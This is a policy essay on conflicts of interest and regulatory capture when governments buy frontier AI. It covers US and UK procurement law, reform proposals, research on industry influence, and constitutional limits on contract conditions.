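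The company has nevertheless won a contract worth up to $200 million and a foreign sale that American taxpayers financed. Kyle Rempfer, the POGO reporter who wrote the investigation, suggested in Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) that one reason is that officials find the idea of a strategic adviser "not as terrifying". An officer who would be wary of a lobbyist may take a call from a respected former colleague.

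Personal trust in a supplier is a poor substitute for testing its forecasts. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* quotes Roy as claiming that about 25,000 of the roughly 32,000 predictions one Rhombus system made in 2023 were accurate. That is 78 percent, but the figure means little unless the buyer knows how hard the predictions were. A program that predicted every morning that North Korea would not launch a missile would be right on most days. A buyer should compare the system with a simple rule like that, using events the company could not have known about when it made its forecasts. Contracting officers could require this test before payment and record every approach, paid or unpaid, made to a commander on a supplier's behalf.

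### When the conflict belongs to the company

GAO decisions since the 1990s have sorted organisational conflicts of interest into three types. A company has unequal access to information if its government work gives it non-public knowledge that helps it win another contract. It creates biased ground rules if it helps write the requirements for a competition it then enters. Its objectivity is impaired if its advice to the government could affect its own business, for example when it evaluates its own product.

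The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements create three opportunities for conflicts of interest. The developers can receive the department's plans for adopting AI, they comment on its strategy, and they forecast the risks of models like their own. The Brennan Center warned in March 2026 that industry leaders were gaining a larger policymaking role in buying, testing and overseeing technologies they profit from. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's conflict rules do not apply to other transaction agreements such as these, so the rules bind the developers only if the negotiators included them.

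Congress tried to strengthen the rules for ordinary contracts with the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act of December 2022. Its sponsors were reacting to the case of McKinsey, a consultancy that had advised the Food and Drug Administration while also working for opioid manufacturers. The Act gave the council that writes the FAR 18 months to update its definitions, add examples and write standard contract clauses, including some that require contractors to disclose conflicts.

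The council missed its June 2024 deadline and published a proposed rule in January 2025, days before the change of administration. The wider FAR rewrite superseded that proposal, and as of September 2026 the rewrite still had no date for final rules. Agencies can still enforce the older conflict rules, but these depend heavily on the judgment of individual contracting officers.

### A developer that writes the test and then bids

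An agency that wants a chatbot to help its staff decide benefit claims might pay a frontier developer to design the test that competing models must take. The developer might propose one set of questions on long case files and another on explaining decisions in plain language.

An AI developer might advise an agency on how to weight a two-part test in which its own model is competing. Its model scores 90 on case files and 70 on explanations, while a competitor's scores 75 and 95. If the agency weights the two parts equally, the competitor wins by 85 to 80. If the developer recommends giving case files 80 percent of the weight, its own model wins by 86 to 79. The developer could honestly defend that recommendation, because reading files correctly is arguably the most important part of the job. The agency would struggle to tell whether the developer had chosen the weights to benefit claimants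 or to favor its own model.

The developer has also seen the questions, so it could train its model on them. The agency can deal with this by writing new questions after the advice ends or by giving every bidder the same practice set. A firewall between the developer's advisers and its sales team may also help. None of these measures corrects biased scoring weights, which favour the developer even if its sales team never learns how they were chosen. If the agency also hired the developer to score the bids, it would have to find someone else to score them.

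Under the published FAR, a company that prepares the statement of work for a contract generally may not supply the product. One of the exceptions matters a good deal for AI, because it lifts the ban if more than one contractor helped to prepare the statement. An agency could therefore consult four large developers together and let all four bid. They might disagree about how to weight the evaluation criteria, which would partly protect the agency, but they could easily agree on requirements that suit large developers and exclude a smaller fifth one.

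The FAR also makes an exception for industry representatives who help prepare specifications under government supervision. Agencies need this help, especially on security flaws that only developers know about. They could accept it more safely by publishing the advice and the name of each company that gave it, then having an evaluator with nothing to sell set the final scoring weights.

### The British comparison

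The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, brings the rules on personal and company conflicts together more fully than American law does. A public body must look for conflicts among everyone who acts for it in a purchase or influences the decision, including ministers. It must prepare a conflicts assessment before it invites bids, keep the assessment up to date and confirm in its public notices that it has done so. If a conflict gives a supplier an unfair advantage that nobody can remove, the body must exclude that supplier.

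The Act also covers advice that companies give before a competition begins. If the agency in the example were British, it would have to ensure that early involvement did not give the developer an unfair advantage, whether or not the agency had paid for the advice. This rule suits AI well because developers give much of their advice for free. The main weakness is that the public body does not have to publish the assessment itself, so outsiders learn that officials considered conflicts but not what they found.

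The British government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These are voluntary statements of shared aims, such as exploring uses of AI in public services and exchanging information on safety. They do not award a contract, so the duty to prepare a conflicts assessment does not apply.

Campaigners objected to the OpenAI memorandum in particular. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns and litigates against large technology companies, called it "hopelessly vague" and warned that public data would be of great commercial value to OpenAI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said AI would be fundamental to improving public services and the economy, and that this could not happen without companies like OpenAI.

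Kyle's answer justifies talking to OpenAI, but it does not cover what happens if the company later bids for work that it helped ministers conceive. The question already arises with Anthropic, which announced in January 2026, eleven months after signing its memorandum, that the government had selected it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the state's main website. Nothing suggests that officials chose it improperly, and it makes one of the best models available. But a conflicts assessment for a project like this should list what the supplier and the government discussed under the memorandum, and officials should publish at least a summary.

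The British government deserves credit for publishing the memoranda when it signed them, whereas the Pentagon released its prototype agreements only after a lawsuit.

### Proposals for reform

American lawmakers have proposed several changes since the start of 2025, mostly in response to Musk and Sacks. None of the bills in the table has become law.

| Proposal | What it would do | Fate |
|---|---|---|
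| Proposed FAR rule, January 2025 | Carry out the 2022 Act on organisational conflicts | Overtaken by the wider FAR rewrite |
| Representative Mark Pocan's "ELON MUSK Act", 2025 | Bar special government employees from holding federal contracts | Not enacted |
| Special government employee bill from Senator Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury, 2025 | Apply stricter conflict rules to temporary advisers and disclose more about them | Not enacted |
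| Defence AI and cloud bill from Senators Warren and Eric Schmitt, 2025 | Protect competition and government data when the Pentagon buys AI | Not enacted as a separate law |
| Bipartisan Senate proposal, October 2026 | Require large AI contractors to report more to the Pentagon | Still a proposal |

Pocan's bill would have applied directly to Musk, since SpaceX held billions of dollars in federal contracts. It would also have stopped a university researcher with a small federal contract from spending ten days advising an agency on model testing. Public Citizen, a consumer group, went further. Its democracy advocate, Jon Golinger, argued in Common Dreams' *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* that Congress should radically reform the special government employee law or eliminate it. Most special government employees are scientists and other specialists on expert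 committees, so if Congress eliminated the law, the government would lose far more in good advice than it would gain in prevented abuse.

Congress could instead set stricter limits for more powerful advisers. An adviser who shapes policy for a whole industry, as Sacks did, would have to publish holdings, waivers and days worked, and the Office of Government Ethics would have to approve any waiver. A scientist who reads grant applications twice a year could stay under the current rules. For companies, Congress could apply the rules on all three types of organisational conflict to any AI advice that an agency uses in a later purchase, including unpaid advice and work under other transaction agreements. A developer could still tell officials what it knows about testing, but it would have to do so publicly or give up the chance to bid.

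## Is buying from AI firms a normal necessity or a route to capture?

Governments have long bought ships, aircraft and software from private companies. Defenders of AI contracts see frontier models as another such purchase. Critics fear that the companies selling the models will end up steering the officials who buy them. How much governments should require of these companies in their contracts depends partly on which side is right.

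### The case for an ordinary purchase

During the Cold War, the Pentagon often paid for the technology it wanted and shaped it from the start. Commercial industry, by contrast, funds and advances most AI, mainly for civilian uses, as the US military lawyer Bowne points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). Bowne argues that the Pentagon cannot adopt AI at the speed and scale it needs without commercial AI companies.

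Most other governments have even less choice. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. A Portuguese ministry that refused to deal with foreign developers would have to do without any of these models.

Officials also need to talk to developers to understand what they are buying. Peter Kyle made this argument for the British government when he defended its memorandum with OpenAI. Even researchers who worry about capture accept much of this argument. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack.

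Defenders can add that competition limits any one supplier's power. The Pentagon had agreements with other developers within months of excluding Anthropic. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic's refusal could not constrain the government, which would get unrestricted AI from another supplier. The article uses this point to argue for legislation, but the same reasoning suggests that no single developer can dictate terms.

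Contractors already face laws against fraud, bribery and false claims. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that agencies most commonly buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. Palantir cited that practice when it objected to the draft civilian AI clause.

This is a convincing case for buying frontier models, but a less convincing one for buying them on ordinary terms. Four developers may compete on price and still all prefer weak testing rules. Fraud law punishes a supplier that lies about its product, but it does not entitle the agency to learn how the product works. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, notes that commercial buying rules treat the government as just another customer, so they are badly suited to compelling disclosure of training data or audit logs.

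The law also needs people to enforce it. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's January AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are depleting the staff who manage government purchases. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, objected to a defence bill that would have cut back the cost data contractors must disclose and the testing that checks their promises. People who defend buying from AI firms by citing existing safeguards cannot consistently support removing those safeguards.

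### What counts as proof of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard. In their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore show three things:

- a defensible account of the public interest, specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong
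- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a significant part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss compare weak claims of capture to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard them quarrelling a few days earlier. The quarrel is a reason to investigate the son, but it doesn't prove his guilt.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars quoted the letter for decades as evidence that the railroads had captured their regulator, though it shows only what one interested observer expected. The clauses that let developers comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy are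 similarly limited evidence of capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. Suppose developers persuade officials to drop cyberattacks from a testing rule that still covers biological weapons. That could be weak capture, and the remedy would be to restore the cyberattack test.

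People often use the danger of capture to argue against regulating AI at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because frontier developers could gain influence over it. It adds that many established groups, including lawyers and media companies, would also have reasons to seek influence because AI threatens their income. These are good reasons to design a regulator carefully. But AI firms would still have opportunities to influence officials without one, because officials would still buy AI and take advice from its makers.

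Carpenter and Moss's standard may be too demanding for some purposes. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* observes that perhaps no historical case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines until its abolition, comes closest, but they have doubts even about that case. Because the standard requires intent, it also excludes a common kind of harm. Officials who work with one company's model for five years may sincerely come to share the company's view of what is safe, without anyone having planned it.

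Accusing a company or an agency of capture should require strong evidence, but preventive rules can rest on less. An official who owns shares in a bidder must stay out of the contract whether or not the shares would have affected the decision. Congress could likewise require suppliers to disclose their advice because the arrangement creates a temptation, without first proving that anyone gave in to it.

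The Pentagon is the federal government's largest technology buyer, and its conditions can become de facto rules well beyond the military, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out. For military AI, this weakens a further objection, that a purchase contract isn't regulation and so cannot be captured in this sense. The objection does work for a contract to supply office software.

### How a supplier could gain influence

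Dependence on a vendor is the most obvious route to capture. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service could change what a military can do in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, was proposing targets in the Iran campaign. A company in that position probably has considerable bargaining power.

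Dependence can lead a government to coerce its supplier as well as to defer to it. Hegseth excluded Anthropic while commanders were still using its model. The supplier's influence may be greater in decisions that attract less attention. An official who knows that a unit cannot replace a model this year has a reason to withhold an embarrassing test result, even if the company never asks for that.

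Low introductory prices can encourage dependence. Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* argues that a $1 deal for government AI increases industry capture. A discount is also ordinary marketing, and taxpayers benefit while it lasts. The risk depends on what happens at renewal, by which time staff may have built hundreds of routines around one product. An agency could limit that risk by agreeing on the renewal price in advance and testing a second model on the same work.

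Reliance on expertise can also affect officials who have no contract to protect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and seek help from dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. An official in this position may lose an argument with a company even when the company is wrong. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", and compared this to disputing a strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

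Staff moving between government and industry can reduce or increase the risk of capture. Officials who have worked at an AI developer know which claims to doubt, but those who hope to work at one have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this movement mattered in early 2024. One thought it could eventually reach "a scale that we see in the defense sector", because a company's fortunes might depend on how an agency interprets one line of law.

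Companies can also use security to argue against regulation. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warn policymakers that rules on general-purpose AI would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. A defence official who wants a new model quickly is likely to be receptive. The warning is sometimes justified, since a rule that delays a tool for finding software flaws could leave military networks exposed. Officials should ask what delay a specific rule would cause. A duty to publish a summary of test results six weeks after deployment would not delay deployment, so a company that cited China to oppose it would need a reason other than delay.

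### What researchers have measured

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked about the goals of regulation and of the companies, then showed interviewees a table of ways industry can exert influence and asked which mattered most.

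| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| Deference to the status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, although public debate about capture often focuses on large firms seeking rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

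The counts reflect what a small, non-random group of experts considered important, not how often a tactic succeeded, and the table may have prompted some answers. Excluding industry employees probably made interviewees more candid, but it also left out people who could have described what companies were trying to achieve. The interviews took place more than a year before the Pentagon's prototype agreements with frontier developers.

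In a newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach more alarming conclusions. They sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Appeals to the national interest were the third most common justification, after claims that regulation stifles innovation and complaints about red tape. Ten instances involved people moving between government and industry, six of them in the United States.

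The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles the researchers drew from a collection they had gathered themselves, but in only 3 percent of the 75 they drew from Reuters coverage around major AI policy events. The articles were also hard to classify. The two annotators for each article first worked separately, choosing exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and having none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

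Birhane and colleagues also count conduct that Carpenter and Moss would not call capture, such as a company disregarding copyright law. That may be a serious wrong, but it does not show that the company changed the law or its enforcement. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot establish any effect on regulation. Their list is useful for deciding where to look for capture, but it does not support their description of capture as an emergency.

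*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

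About 16 percent of the research works that businesses cited came from their own organisation, compared with 40 percent for universities. But 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review.

These results count against the idea that companies win by putting a lot of evidence in public comments. They are much weaker evidence about private influence. A company that can brief officials in person has less need to put its evidence in a public comment, so a comment with little evidence could come from a company with either little influence or a lot. Tran and colleagues also cite Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

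None of the three studies compares government contractors with other companies. They support general precautions against industry influence more than they support singling out contractors.

### What contractor-specific duties could cost

Bowne's research supports the worry that companies will avoid public work. He surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of all sizes, interviewed some of them, and concluded that the Pentagon's contract law and purchasing practices were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Companies preferred flexible contracts that they could negotiate and win quickly. Despite the obstacles, they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer.

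His findings concern purchasing procedures more than safety duties, and the two can impose very different costs. A developer that has already tested its model for dangerous capabilities can publish a summary of the results cheaply, but rebuilding its accounting system for one customer would cost much more. Officials could therefore add a few disclosure duties and still reduce the risk of losing suppliers by cutting unnecessary paperwork.

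Small suppliers would still struggle with any duty that has a high fixed cost. A $500,000 outside evaluation would add 0.25 percent to the cost of a $200 million contract but 25 percent to the cost of a $2 million one. The smaller company might drop out, leaving the agency more dependent on the large developers whose influence the duty was supposed to limit. An agency could pay for the evaluation itself, or let a small supplier rely on tests of the underlying model and check only what it has changed. Small businesses are already exempt from parts of the contractor ethics clause, which is a useful precedent, but a complete exemption would be unwise for a small company that handles dangerous biological work.

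The third cost is that officials may use the conditions to punish a company. Before Hegseth carried out his threat, Daniel Castro warned in Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that using a supply-chain label to force a company to accept terms would turn a purchasing disagreement into coercion. By May, Whitford's *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (2026) described federal contracts as the administration's means of influencing developers.

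Duties that serve the public also carry this danger. A requirement that suppliers be "responsible" would let an official cancel a critic's contract and cite safety. A rule requiring companies to publish the results of five named tests within 60 days is much harder to abuse, because anyone can check whether they complied. Judgments that cannot be this precise, such as whether a model is safe enough to use, should come with written reasons and a right to appeal to someone outside the agency that manages the contract.

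Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that governments can use purchasing requirements to shape military AI during its design. This gives supporters of contract conditions a reply to the cost argument, because fixing a fault at that stage is usually cheaper than withdrawing a system that soldiers already use. The reply is strongest for the product the agency is buying, and does little to answer the objection that a model's danger depends on its capabilities, regardless of who buys it.

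### Legal limits on contract conditions

The president's power to impose such conditions is uncertain, as litigation over COVID-19 vaccine requirements showed. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to add a clause requiring federal contractors to follow workplace safety rules. The rules required vaccination for employees who worked on a covered contract or shared a workplace with someone who did. Biden relied on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act (the Procurement Act), which Trump also invoked for his November 2026 order on contractors.

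Appeals courts disagreed about whether the Act gave Biden this power. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits blocked enforcement, while the Ninth upheld the mandate (*A Missed Opportunity*, Cardozo Law Review). In the Eleventh Circuit's August 2022 opinion, written by Judge Grant, the majority would not treat the Act's statement of purpose as a source of power and looked instead for a clear grant of authority from Congress (Haws, Harutyunyan and Bhabha 2022). The Fifth Circuit upheld another injunction that December.

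The majority in the Eleventh Circuit relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to let an agency decide matters of vast economic and political significance. One judge dissented from that part of the reasoning. According to Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate* (2022), he argued that Congress had given this power to the president, who answers to voters, rather than to an unaccountable agency. In April 2023 the Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *Mayes v. Biden*, where Judge Bennett held that the doctrine does not apply to the president. Biden ended the mandate the next month, the Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision as moot, and the Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

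For AI, the legality of a condition depends largely on how closely it relates to what the government is buying. An agency that requires a supplier to test the model its staff will use is checking the quality of its purchase, which even a narrow reading of the Act should allow. If the president required contractors to get clearance before releasing any frontier model to the public, the condition would govern their dealings with everyone else. A court that rejected the vaccine mandate could well reject that too. Congress could remove much of the doubt by authorising the condition by statute.

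The First Amendment sets a separate limit. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government generally may not make people give up free speech to get a benefit, even one it had no duty to provide. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court applied this protection to a Kansas trash hauler who said he had lost his county contract for criticising local officials. Courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer, so the protection is not absolute.

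In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving federal money to fight HIV. The Court reasoned that the government may decide which activities its money supports, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

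This distinction would allow an agency to buy only chatbots that give its staff politically neutral answers. The agency could not safely require the developer to make its public chatbot express the government's opinions, or to stop criticising government AI policy. A duty to publish factual test results for the model the agency buys should be much easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions about the social effects of every model the company makes, because the results concern the purchased product.

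Such conditions can still be hard to enforce fairly, as the two courts' opposite rulings on Anthropic's speech claim showed. Writing clear conditions before any dispute would make it harder for officials to disguise a punishment and for companies to present an ordinary commercial loss as a free speech case.

### How to tell engagement from capture

Frequent meetings between officials and suppliers are consistent with both normal purchasing and capture. An investigator would need to trace particular requests through to particular decisions to tell which is happening.

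| Question | Suggests ordinary engagement | Suggests capture | Evidence now public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company request? | A change to a term that suppliers could not meet | Less scrutiny, with no good practical reason | Comments on the civilian AI clause, but little of the advice given to the Pentagon |
| Why did officials change course? | New evidence, or advice from several independent sources | Pressure or personal access, with no new evidence | Successive drafts of the civilian clause, and press accounts of some White House decisions |
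| Who benefited? | The agency or the public, as well as the company | The company, at the public's expense | Final texts, but few measurements of their effects |
| Did suppliers get easier treatment than similar firms? | No | Yes, and their contracts explain why | Very little, because the rules for voluntary model reviews are secret |

Trump's refusal in May 2026 to sign a stronger order on model testing comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Press accounts describe deliberate lobbying by David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, and a change of policy soon afterwards. A critic would still have to show that the stronger order would have served the public better and that Trump would have signed it without the lobbying. Someone who thinks the testing would mainly have delayed useful models could describe the lobbying as good advice. Disclosure rules for contractors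 might not have revealed it, since the two men's access to Trump did not depend on a government contract.

Evidence on whether contractors get easier treatment would be the most useful for deciding whether they need special duties, and the government probably already holds much of it. CAISI has agreements to test models from five developers that do different amounts of federal business. It could publish how long each review took, what problems it found and whether the developer fixed them before release. If large suppliers repeatedly released models with the kinds of problems that delayed other developers' releases, investigators would have a specific pattern to explain. Five companies are too few for a reliable statistical comparison, so investigators would also need the officials' written reasons in each case.
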